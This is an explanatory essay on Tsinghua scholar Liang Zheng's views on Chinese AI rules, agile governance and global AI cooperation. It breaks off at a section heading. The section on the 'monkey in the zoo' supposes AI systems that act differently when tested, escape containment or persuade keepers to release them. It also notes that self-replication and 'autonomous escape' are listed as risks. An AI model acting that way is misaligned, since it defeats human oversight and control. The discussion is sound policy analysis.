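# Liang Zheng on Chinese AI Regulation and Global AI Governance

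## Who is Liang Zheng, and where does he speak about AI?

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In interviews, articles and lectures, he explains and defends China's rules on artificial intelligence, and he argues that international rules on AI have to include China. He often does so in English, through Chinese state media aimed at readers abroad.

China began writing binding rules for AI early. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, dates the first major one to 2021. It covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what users of news or shopping apps see next. A 2022 regulation covered "deep synthesis", which means text, images, sound or video that AI generates or alters. ChatGPT appeared five days after officials finalised that regulation, and they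 responded with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Each of these rules covers one family of applications, whereas the European Union's AI Act covers the technology as a whole. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which mainly controls online content, led the drafting.

At Tsinghua, Liang is a professor in the School of Public Policy and Management, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), head of the Center for AI Governance, and deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy. The university lists these posts above its copy of his interview with CGTN (2024), China's state-run international broadcaster.

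Liang trained as an economist. According to an older Tsinghua University biography, *Liang Zheng*, he entered the economics department of Nankai University in 1993 and left with a doctorate in 2003. He moved to Tsinghua that year as a postdoctoral researcher and began teaching there in 2006. The biography lists his research interests as innovation policy, intellectual property and standards, the globalisation of research and development, and innovation management. It does not list AI, though this may only reflect the age of the page, which still gives his rank as associate professor. By then he had also consulted for the state on the 12th and 13th Five-Year Plans and represented China at meetings of the OECD's science and technology policy committee. He therefore came to AI from the study of how governments promote technology, which is relevant context for his claim that regulation helps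 an industry grow.

### The institute and its part in Chinese rulemaking

I-AIIG is a research and policy-advice institute inside the university. Its dean is Xue Lan, and its vice deans are Liang and Xiao Qian. Its academic committee has at least one foreign member, Christoph Lütge, who directs the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. Liang visited Lütge in the summer of 2023. I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM’s Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the trip as the first to an international partner after the pandemic.

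Much of the institute's work takes place at or around the United Nations. On 6 July 2026, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In September, I-AIIG took part in a session in New York during the General Assembly.

Sheehan's 2023 study is the usual starting point for judging how much any of this affects Chinese law. Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as a funnel with four layers: events in the real world, the ideology of the Communist Party and its leader Xi Jinping, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions, and finally the ministries that write the text. He places I-AIIG in the world of ideas. He singles out I-AIIG and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, among the think tanks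 and scholars that feed into rulemaking. He credits I-AIIG with sophisticated reports that drew lessons from how other countries govern algorithms and made recommendations for China.

Sheehan's short list of notable scholars in the debate includes Liang and Xue Lan, along with Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. This is recognition from an outside specialist that Liang takes part in the debate, but Sheehan does not tie any clause of any regulation to him, and cautions that the public debates do not settle policy.

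In his next paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces the protections for delivery workers in the 2021 rules to a magazine exposé that drew on research by sociologists, including Sun Ping. He traces the term "deep synthesis" to a report by the research arm of the technology company Tencent, which wanted a milder word than "deepfake". He finds two possible sources for the algorithm registry, the database in which companies must file details of their systems: a Chinese legal scholar's 2016 proposal and a New York City directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. His account of these origins mentions neither Liang nor I-AIIG.

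This silence is weak evidence. Sheehan reports that most of the drafting happened in private. The CAC may consult over a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it, and it does not always publish their names. The 2024 paper also leaves the generative AI rules for a later study, covering only the rules of 2021 and 2022. Liang may well have advised on at least one of the regulations, but nobody has shown this publicly. The two papers show at most that his institute was a recognised source of advice by 2023.

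The newer evidence of official standing concerns the dean, Xue Lan. He chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's newsletter profile *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. This committee apparently issued the 2019 principles and 2021 ethical norms described in Sheehan's overview of Chinese AI policy, both of which are non-binding guidance. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) records that Xue also spoke on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, at a meeting on existential risks from AI convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. Being Xue's vice dean does not give Liang a seat on the committee, and none of this evidence shows how much weight Liang's own advice carries in Beijing.

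### Interviews, articles and lectures

Liang's dated statements on AI take several forms:

- March 2024: CGTN interviewed him on camera for the first episode of a *Tech Talk* series, about the effect of regulation on AI and China's role in global governance. Tsinghua reposted the video and the text on 5 March.
- 6 February 2025: the English-language newspaper China Daily ran an opinion piece by him. A Tsinghua website published a Chinese digest a week later, China Daily's *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025), whose title means "Liang Zheng: China is shaping AI governance mechanisms".
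- 26 September 2025: he answered questions in China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025), three days after Premier Li Qiang had unveiled the initiative of that name in New York.
- 3 October 2025: CGTN's *Expert* (2025) reported his remarks on a special television programme about China's Global Governance Initiative, a proposal for reforming international institutions in general. (It is easy to confuse with the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement of principles for AI.)
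- 17 April 2026: he gave the keynote at an online conference, "Artificial Intelligence and China's Global Influence", which the Institut Barcelona d'Estudis Internacionals ran together with I-AIIG.
- 5 August 2026: he and the Brazilian computer scientist Virgílio Almeida led lectures and discussions on the ethics of AI for more than 300 participants in an international competition. I-AIIG lists the event on its home page.

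China Daily and CGTN both answer to the Communist Party's publicity department. This affects the questions Liang is asked and the answers they publish. Their quotations may still be accurate, and Tsinghua would hardly have reposted the 2024 interview if he had objected to it. In the autumn of 2025 each outlet asked him about a new government initiative, and it is hard to imagine either publishing a lukewarm reply. His praise for those initiatives is therefore less informative than, say, his remark in the 2024 interview that companies had complained about regulation slowing them down, a point the broadcaster did not need him to make.

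Editors also shape how Liang's views appear. China Daily labels the September interview as excerpts and adds that the views don't necessarily represent those of the newspaper. The disclaimer marks the opinions as Liang's own, but the newspaper still chose the excerpts. In October, the headline on CGTN's report called the Global Governance Initiative "key" to inclusive AI governance. In a direct quote in the report, Liang is milder, saying the initiative offers "helpful ideas and guidelines".

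The 2024 CGTN interview needs careful reading to separate Liang's statements from the reporter's. It quotes Liang's warning that AI "may act against human beings." The statement that China "has made very useful explorations in the field" is neither in quotation marks nor attributed to him, so it could be from either of them. The reporter wrote the closing paragraphs, about the Chinese labelling rules and about steps in Europe and the United States. In one of them, the reporter wrongly says that the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act in June 2023. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position that month and held the final vote in March 2024, after the interview.

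The February 2025 opinion piece should be the best source for Liang's views, since he wrote it under his own byline rather than speaking through an interviewer. The English original is the better text to use, because the Chinese digest refers to Liang in the third person and breaks his argument into numbered points, so its phrasing is an editor's.

I-AIIG's own report on the Barcelona keynote, *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026), is almost entirely paraphrase and quotes only one sentence. I-AIIG also co-organised the conference, so Liang was as much a host as a guest, and the invitation is weak evidence of his reputation abroad. But the report links to a recording of the full conference, so readers can check a doubtful paraphrase against what he said. Most of the other reports don't allow this.

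### The forums in Shanghai and Hong Kong

I-AIIG runs its own forum at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Liang has played a visible part in the last two.

Liang moderated the event on 27 July 2025. The guests included Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, and Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, who spoke by video. Xue Lan presented a research report on global AI governance and then led a conversation between Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former chief research and strategy officer, and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States. Xiong Yu of the University of Surrey ran the closing roundtable. I-AIIG's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) reports the views of about ten speakers but not Liang's.

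That makes misattribution easy. John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, said that America is fixated on winning the AI race, Europe is busy with discussions, and China builds frameworks. He was complaining that nobody coordinates the three, but the contrast sounds like something the Chinese moderator might say.

Liang had a larger role on 18 July 2026, two days after the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed, launched in Shanghai. He introduced a series of studies on how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and transport. These apparently continue a book series whose first four volumes his colleague Xiao Qian launched at the previous forum. Volumes on logistics, telecommunications, culture and tourism, energy and the creative industries are forthcoming. The work is descriptive,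 and presenting it did not require him to take a position on how to regulate these uses.

He then moderated a roundtable on what China can contribute to global AI governance. Three of his five panellists came from Tsinghua, one from the technology company Huawei and one from a vehicle-testing institute of the China Merchants group. Xiao Qian's roundtable earlier that day had speakers from UNESCO, UNICEF and an American consultancy. A panel drawn only from Chinese institutions was unlikely to ask whether other countries want China's contribution. Topics included AI agents, AI's energy use and connected cars. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports that participants stressed the balance between innovation and safety. It attributes this view to the panel as a whole, so it may not be Liang's own, although he had used similar language in his April keynote.

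These accounts are probably right about who chaired which session, since the named guests in the room would notice an error. They are less reliable on how important the event was. I-AIIG called the 2026 forum its "largest and most successful WAIC forum to date", with more than 300 people in the room and over 150,000 online views. A year earlier, it had counted over 500 on-site registrations and nearly half a million livestream viewers. Some of the 500 may have registered without staying. The online figures are harder to reconcile, because one viewer can produce several views, so 150,000 views would normally mean fewer than 150,000 people. I-AIIG's own figures contradict its claim, unless it was using some other measure, such as the number of partners or new publications.

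The latest large event was the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore held in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, names four speakers. The one from Tsinghua was Yang Bin, who heads I-AIIG's management committee. Liang is not among the four, but he may have spoken at one of the several other dialogues and parallel sessions, whose speakers the report does not list.

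## What does he mean by agile governance, and how does he defend China's generative AI rules?

Liang defends China's AI rules as a case of agile governance (敏捷治理), in which regulators write limited rules early and revise them as they learn. In *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Hua traces the phrase to a World Economic Forum white paper from January 2018. The United Nations has since adopted the word "agile" in its Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

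### Agile governance according to Xue Lan and Liang

Xue Lan, Liang's dean, explained the general concept to Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance* (2026), an episode of the Sinica podcast. They start from the "pacing problem", the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast the law can follow. Regulators normally study a problem until they think they have left no gaps, then take a draft to experts and stakeholders and through a formal procedure. With AI, Xue says, the technology has changed by the time they finish. He wants regulators to move fast and accept that their rules will be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. He also wants them to stop treating companies as opponents in a game of cat and mouse. The episode's outline also includes light-touch tools.

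Rules written this way will contain mistakes, so it matters who finds and corrects them. Consultation can catch some before a rule takes effect, and revision has to correct the rest. Regulators also need to decide which services deserve their attention. In *人工智能敏捷治理实践* ("Agile AI governance in practice"), Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing (2024) argue that hierarchical bureaucracies handle uncertainty badly, and that sorting AI applications into classes helps these bureaucracies choose suitable tools for each industry. China's rules include a similar idea, "classified and graded supervision", which sets duties by type of service and level of risk.

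Liang describes agile governance in two sentences of his February 2025 China Daily article. He writes that China is exploring a "flexible governance model" in which governments, scientists and companies manage risks together and share what works. The Chinese digest on Tsinghua's website uses the term 敏捷治理 (agile governance), so "flexible governance" is a looser English name for the same concept. He does not explain there who decides when a rule needs changing, or what happens when a company and a regulator disagree about a risk.

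Zeng Xiong, Liang and Zhang Hui (2024) go much further in an academic paper, *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* ("Improving the soft-law governance of AI"), where they ask how far binding law can deal with AI at all. Liang is the second of three authors and Zhang Hui is the corresponding author, so the wording may not be Liang's, but he put his name to the argument.

They too begin with the pacing problem. Statutes take a long time to pass and are hard to amend, but ChatGPT reached 100 million active users in two months, and harm that spreads that fast is hard to reverse. The risks also change after release, as developers add new data and build a model into new products, so lawmakers cannot list the dangerous uses in advance. The authors doubt that even the EU's system of four risk levels will work for generative AI.

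They propose starting with "soft law", which they call a "ferryman" (摆渡人) for hard law. Soft law consists of standards, guidelines, codes of conduct and pledges that the state does not enforce. Officials and companies can try out a rule in this form, correct it, and make it binding law once it works.

According to the paper, this often goes badly in China. Tencent, Alibaba and the facial-recognition company Megvii had all set up ethics committees, but the authors found no review cases or transparency reports from them. An internet industry association had issued dozens of pledges, but companies seldom told it the pledges were useful. Standards bodies tend to write drafts with industry contacts and invite outside comments after the text is settled, which puts small companies at a disadvantage.

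Their best example comes from the car industry. In July 2023 sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, promised, among other things, not to disrupt the market with abnormal prices. The industry association soon deleted the clause because it went against the spirit of China's antitrust law. Competitors who write rules together may well favor themselves, which is a problem for any model built on partnership with companies. The authors recommend official review of industry codes, outside audits and certification, and faster work on a national AI law. The China Daily article contains none of these criticisms.

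In his April 2026 keynote in Barcelona, Liang said that China's approach had become more institutionalised, scenario-based and systematic, according to I-AIIG's report. He named data security, algorithm regulation and ethical standards as parts of that approach. "AI governance requires a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention," he said.

The word "institutionalised" fits the path from soft law to hard law. "Scenario-based" is harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper, which argues that judging risk by the scenario of use stops working once a single model can do many tasks. Liang may have changed his mind, or he may just have been describing official policy, but the report's paraphrase is too brief to tell.

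### From the April draft to the July rules

Liang applied the idea to the Interim Measures soon after they took effect in August 2023. In *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, an article for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Gong (2023) paraphrases him in one sentence as saying that the measures reflect a change in governance, with regulators adopting a more flexible method for a technology whose effects are unpredictable. The longer analysis in the article comes from Yin Ximing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who praises the "registration system", which in his view leaves companies free to innovate as long as they uphold trust and safety.

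The drafting history gives Liang's comment some support. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. On 13 July, the CAC and six other government bodies released a much milder text. Cai Peng (2023) of the law firm Zhong Lun set the two versions side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* ("The Interim Measures compared"). These are the main differences:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
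|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Serving the public in China; research and internal use fall outside |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
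| Unlawful output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | All services, before they open to the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No fine of their own |
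| Supervision | No grading by type or risk | "Classified and graded" |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values; a list of banned content | Must uphold core socialist values; the list now includes harming the national image |

The narrower scope probably mattered most to companies. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"), write that it greatly reduced the legal burden at the research stage and reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally. They attribute the change to feedback from industry and the public and a better appreciation of technical limits. No chatbot developer could have met a duty to produce only true content.

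Dropping the fines was a smaller concession than it looks. Even the maximum fine would have meant little to a large technology company. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, officials can still order a provider to suspend its service and impose penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The new principle of graded supervision also had little detail at first. Article 3 states it, but Article 16 leaves the ministries to write the rules. Leaving the details for later is consistent with agile governance, but regulators might also have done it because they had not yet decided what the grades should be.

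Kawashima Fujio (2025) of Kobe University calls the July text a sharp turn towards innovation in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"). He attributes the draft's strictness to the CAC, which manages online opinion and has close ties to the party's propaganda department. The ministries for science and industry were among the bodies that joined the CAC for the final version.

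Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies have also successfully lobbied for changes at the drafting stage (*Move fast, but obey the rules*, The Star, 2026). What Xue calls partnership can therefore look like lobbying to outsiders. I-AIIG also has ties to the industry, since it wrote a draft paper with Alibaba, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"). In it, they expect China's framework for generative AI to keep changing with the technology.

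The newspaper report slightly overstates how much the rules changed. It describes the draft as requiring training data to reflect core socialist values, but the draft's clause on those values covered generated content. The final text still regulates training data.

The Interim Measures also depart from the sequence that Liang and his co-authors later recommended. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, regulators went straight to hard law, which he and his co-authors define as any text that a state body issues and backs with force. But ministries can issue and change the measures without the full legislature, which makes them more flexible than a statute.

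### Does a red line help the industry?

Some experts had defended the draft by comparing rules to brakes. Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said it was right to fit a car with brakes before it goes on the road (quoted in Li, 2023, *Setting Guardrails for Generative AI*). Liang makes a more economic argument, that regulation is good for the companies themselves.

Liang made this case in his March 2024 interview with CGTN. Guo (2024) reports in *Tech Talk* that he acknowledged complaints from companies, which felt that they were already not developing very fast and that new norms would slow them further. He replied that "if there is no such red line, the risk of its development is greater", where "red line" means a basic limit set by regulation. He said that rules and standards help the industry develop better, but did not explain how.

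Rules may prevent accidents, which can set back a whole industry. Chinese carmakers had expected the government to approve certain autonomous driving systems in 2025 and were preparing for mass production. That March, three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. Regulators then slowed approvals, The Star reports. A stricter limit might have prevented the crash and spared the other carmakers the delay, but nobody has shown that it would have.

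Written limits may also be easier to plan around than sudden punishment. In a 2024 article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang writes that China's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 was fast and erratic enough to deter investors. Clear rules could have reduced investors' fear.

But the AI rules still leave some things unclear. When the AI developer Zhipu filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, The Star reports, it told investors that complying with at least six sets of AI rules was a heavy burden, and that it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so this is weak evidence of how heavy the burden actually is. It does suggest that companies can find it hard to tell where Liang's red line is.

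The exemption for internal use offers a rough way to test his claim. If he is right, public chatbots should have gained more investment or user trust, or suffered fewer sudden shutdowns, than AI tools that companies use only internally. If the companies are right, launches should have been delayed and money should have moved into the exempt uses. Figures on how long security assessments take and how many services fail them would help, but Liang gave none in the interview.

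DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all released strong models since late 2024, so the rules evidently did not stop Chinese companies from advancing. This does not show that the rules helped, because the state was also promoting AI as a source of growth and the companies were trying to catch up with American rivals.

### Lenient enforcement and political control

Zhang explains differently why the rules help industry. She argues that the Interim Measures and several local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection, and that they mainly signal to companies and officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow. The government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little incentive to be strict with them. American export controls on chips and China's weak economy in 2023 reduced that incentive further. Zhang thinks this leniency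 may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but that it risks accidents or even disasters if regulation lags.

Liang and Zhang both think the rules help the industry, Liang because the limits reduce risk and Zhang because the state does not enforce them strictly. If Zhang is right, the growth of Chinese AI is not evidence for Liang's argument, since the limits would have done little to constrain companies as they grew.

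Zhang does not consider all of China's AI regulation lenient. She writes that China was the first and only country to require what amounts to a licence before launch, because generative AI services that can shape public opinion must undergo security assessments and file their algorithms. She cites lawyers who found these assessments notably stricter than earlier ones for online services. Yin's description of the registration system as permissive therefore seems too generous.

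Enforcement has also picked up since she wrote. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). The campaign's targets included missing filings, weak security review, poor control of training data, unlabelled AI content and false information. Researchers could check whether domestic companies still get lenient treatment by counting penalties by offence and company.

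The strictest parts of the system concern information, and political control is central to them. Article 4 bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Article 17 requires a security assessment when a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A model's ability to cause physical harm does not trigger it. Kawashima finds that CAC rules for online information that took effect in 2020 ban much the same content, and he traces the assessment back to 2018 rules for services such as blogs and chats. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that California's new AI law makes companies plan for AI that escapes human control or kills many people, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

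The reasons Liang gives for restricting AI do not explain why the rules forbid chatbots from harming the national image. In the CGTN interview, he justified restrictions by the danger that AI might act against people, which he called "uncontrollable risk". In the 2025 article, he listed the risks of deepfakes, fraud and autonomous weapons.

His argument could extend to it. Chinese companies faced punishment over content before any rules on generative AI existed. In 2018, app stores temporarily removed the news app Toutiao over material its algorithms had recommended, and officials ordered corrections. With a published list, developers at least know what to filter. But on this reading, the red line protects companies from their own government, which is a much less appealing benefit than preventing accidents.

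Liang does not answer either objection in the interview or the 2025 article, and I-AIIG's report on the 2026 keynote mentions no reply. He comes closest in the 2024 paper, where he and his co-authors warn regulators against using soft law to impose hard regulation and bypass the normal legislative process. The warning is about how officials make rules, not about political censorship.

### The rules since 2023

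Regulators have mostly added new rules alongside the Interim Measures. Legal 500's account of the measures mentions no amendment, three years after they took effect. If agile governance includes correcting rules already in force, the measures are not yet a good example of it.

Labelling of AI-generated content follows the path from soft law to hard law more closely. The Interim Measures repeated an existing duty to label generated images and videos. Zeng, Liang and Zhang Hui noted that the platforms Zhihu, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had responded with their own labelling rules and tools, and predicted that such practices would become an important source for national standards. A voluntary national guideline appeared in August 2023. Binding measures and a mandatory technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and platforms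 that distribute the content must check for the hidden ones. A national standard did come, as the three predicted, but it is unclear how much of it came from the platforms' own practices.

Ethics review has similarly become more binding. Since March 2026, trial measures have required organisations to set up internal ethics committees. Some high-risk projects may also need review by outside experts, including AI that can influence human behaviour and highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings. The 2024 paper had recommended a legal duty of this kind because voluntary committees had achieved so little. Many others were probably asking for the same thing, so the match is not evidence that the paper influenced the measures.

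The newest measures, which took effect in July 2026, cover human-like AI services such as companion chatbots. Providers must disclose that users are talking to an AI, guard against emotional dependence and protect minors. The December 2025 draft also required companies to build emotional profiles of users so that they could step in when someone showed signs of self-harm. The Star reports that the draft again required companies to train chatbots only on government-approved information, and analysts thought several of its provisions would be technically difficult to follow.

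China still has no general AI law. The national legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. Two groups of scholars have written their own drafts. But a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute, with a general commitment to support innovation and strengthen ethics and supervision.

Liang's views on the latest rules are harder to find. The 2024 paper predates both the binding labelling measures and the measures on human-like services. I-AIIG's report on his April 2026 keynote mentions neither.

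## What dangers does he see, and how should countries deal with them together?

The danger Liang describes in most detail is "uncontrollable risk", the possibility that AI acts against people. In the 2024 CGTN interview, Guo reports, Liang called the causal workings of large models a "black box". He said the risk arises because scientists cannot yet explain the models' emergent abilities, skills that appear as models grow without engineers designing them.

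This skips a step, because a system that nobody can explain is not necessarily dangerous. Doctors relied on general anaesthetics for over a century without fully understanding how they work. They could do so because they had used the drugs on huge numbers of patients, and because a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A capable AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and it will meet situations that no tester thought of, so good test results can't rule out bad behaviour later. Liang may have had something like this in mind, but he does not state it explicitly in the interview.

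### The monkey in the zoo

Liang asked how people could tell a different form of intelligence what is good for them. He compared this to telling a monkey what to do. Since "you can't communicate with it", he said, people can only put it in a zoo or impose restrictions.

He is right that control does not require understanding. A zookeeper can fence in a monkey without knowing what it thinks, and a company can cut an AI system off from the internet, require a person to approve its payments or shut it down without knowing how it works inside.

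But unlike zookeepers, who don't make their monkeys, developers train their models and reward them for some kinds of behaviour, so they can influence a model long before anyone has to contain it. People also talk to chatbots all day, and the chatbots mostly do what people ask. But conversation can't settle whether a model that gives agreeable answers would still behave well if it had the chance to do otherwise.

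The comparison also makes the problem look too easy. A fence holds a monkey because the monkey is less clever than the people who built it. An AI system cleverer than its keepers might find a gap in the fence or talk someone into opening the gate. A zoo also keeps its animals in one place, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can run a copy without restraints. Liang made the remark in passing in a six-minute video interview, and it may not deserve this much scrutiny, but it is the closest he comes there to saying how people should restrain such a system.

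### AI that outpaces the rules

In *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, Liang (2025) worries more about how fast AI is advancing. He writes that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, that large models are becoming more autonomous, and that without new frameworks, "AI could outpace regulations, leading to catastrophic consequences". He does not describe these consequences or say how likely he thinks they are.

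Agile governance is harder to practise between countries than within one, because a treaty needs the consent of every government that joins it. Liang calls for an "adaptive" framework but doesn't say how governments could amend it quickly.

Liang's 2024 warning came early by Chinese standards. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of large models as a distant, low priority while China's own models lagged behind. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly of "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She adds that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Liang's meaning is clear in his interview because he locates the danger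 in the AI itself.

Liang seems to have made no published comment, in English or Chinese, on how to make the most advanced ("frontier") models safe, including which tests to run, what results should block a release, or whether to pause development. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a joint initiative on AI governance that, according to Jiang (2026) in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*, lists loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" among the risks. Liang commented on the initiative, but Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* reports only his comments on slow governance, widening gaps in capability between countries and the difficulty of reaching consensus.

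His dean, Xue Lan, goes further, telling People's Daily in an interview translated by Pekingnology (2026) that loss of control is the most concerning kind of AI risk and that the world must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. Xue also spoke at a closed-door meeting on frontier safety that I-AIIG co-hosted in Shanghai in July 2026. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) does not name Liang, though he could have been among the more than 70 participants.

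### Arms control and climate change

Liang argues that countries should cooperate on AI because some risks are common to all of them and need common rules. In the CGTN interview, he concluded that the UK's AI Safety Summit and any special agency for regulating AI "must involve China". He argued that even rivals should be able to agree on how to handle threats from AI, since the two sides in the Cold War agreed on some nuclear arms control.

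The precedent does show that governments can limit a dangerous technology without trusting each other, but those governments could check on each other. The first Soviet-American limits on offensive weapons, in 1972, covered missile launchers, which both sides could count from satellites. Later treaties added on-site inspections. An AI model is a file that a spy could copy onto a drive and carry out of the building. The nearest thing to a missile silo is a large data centre, which is hard to hide and holds chips that inspectors could count. Counting them would show how much computing power a country has, but not what it is used for, since the same chips can train a weather model or a system for attacking computer networks.

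Another difference is that the governments that signed the nuclear treaties owned the warheads, whereas private companies develop most of the leading AI models. A government would first need domestic laws that bind those companies, and it could do little about a model its developer had already published for download.

The comparison works better for military AI, where governments are in charge. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, Xiao (2026) warns that AI is moving into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to confirm this, but each may keep the promise anyway because it doesn't want software to start a nuclear war.

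Arms control is also hard to reconcile with Liang's dislike of exclusive clubs. The main Cold War limits were agreements between two superpowers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons while requiring other members to forgo them. Xue says that perhaps only China and the United States can now afford to develop the largest models. If so, the nuclear precedent supports talks between those two more than it supports a forum of 190 countries.

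Liang also compares AI with climate change, saying, "You can't solve this problem without China." His main reason in 2024 was that China might lead the world in the number of people using digital tools, and so may meet many problems first. The argument has grown stronger since, because Chinese companies now build models close to the frontier. A safety rule that only American companies followed would not cover those models.

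China's participation matters even more for AI governance than for climate policy in one respect. Each country's emissions add to the total, so cuts by some countries help even if others refuse, whereas a single careless developer could be enough to create uncontrollable AI. If Liang is right, China's participation is necessary, but he gives little reason to think it would be sufficient. Nearly every country belongs to the UN climate convention, and global emissions have still risen since governments signed it in 1992.

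### Three faults in the current system

In the 2025 article, Liang sees three problems with how countries now deal with AI. Western countries have formed "exclusive circles" for ideological reasons, which erodes trust. Many countries in the Global South lack infrastructure, technology and trained people, which leaves them more exposed to disruption. The system is also fragmented, with countries competing to set the standards.

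He doesn't name any of the circles. He was blunter in 2024, when he accused the United States and some Western countries of excluding others in the name of "so-called security and value". Oddly, the article's list of encouraging developments includes the AI safety institutes of the United States, Canada, the UK, Singapore and Japan, which helped to found an international network in November 2024 that had no Chinese member.

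The United Nations has made similar complaints. Its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, as 富 (2026) notes in *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* The UN's advisers looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. This is good evidence for Liang, but his allies overstate it. In a commentary for Science and Technology Daily, Mao Li writes that 118 countries were almost completely shut out of discussions on AI governance. But all UN members have seats in the General Assembly, which passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China.

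To remedy these faults, Liang wants countries to set up an open platform for dialogue and an inclusive mechanism within the UN framework, help poorer countries build their own capacity, and share more of what works. The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva has since been a step in this direction.

Liang emphasizes capacity because of the claim that "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". He presents this as China's position and clearly approves of it. On this view, a country without computing power, data or engineers has more to fear from being left behind than from a rogue machine, because it will depend on foreign systems, lose jobs to them and have nobody who can regulate them.

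陈柏珲, who heads a digital economy institute in Singapore, told Xinhua that controlling risks without helping poorer countries may create a new technological inequality, and that global AI safety will be more secure once more countries can both develop and govern AI. His safety argument is plausible for regulation, since a country needs skilled staff to test a foreign model. It is less convincing for development, because more developers of powerful models also means more places where something can go wrong.

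If AI could spiral out of human control, as Liang warns in the same article, it is hard to see how slow development could be the greatest danger for the world as a whole. It might be for Laos or Ethiopia, but China is already near the front in AI, and there the slogan mostly serves as a reason to keep going. By April 2026 Liang was using more balanced wording. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that China has consistently placed equal emphasis on development and security.

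### The initiatives he supports

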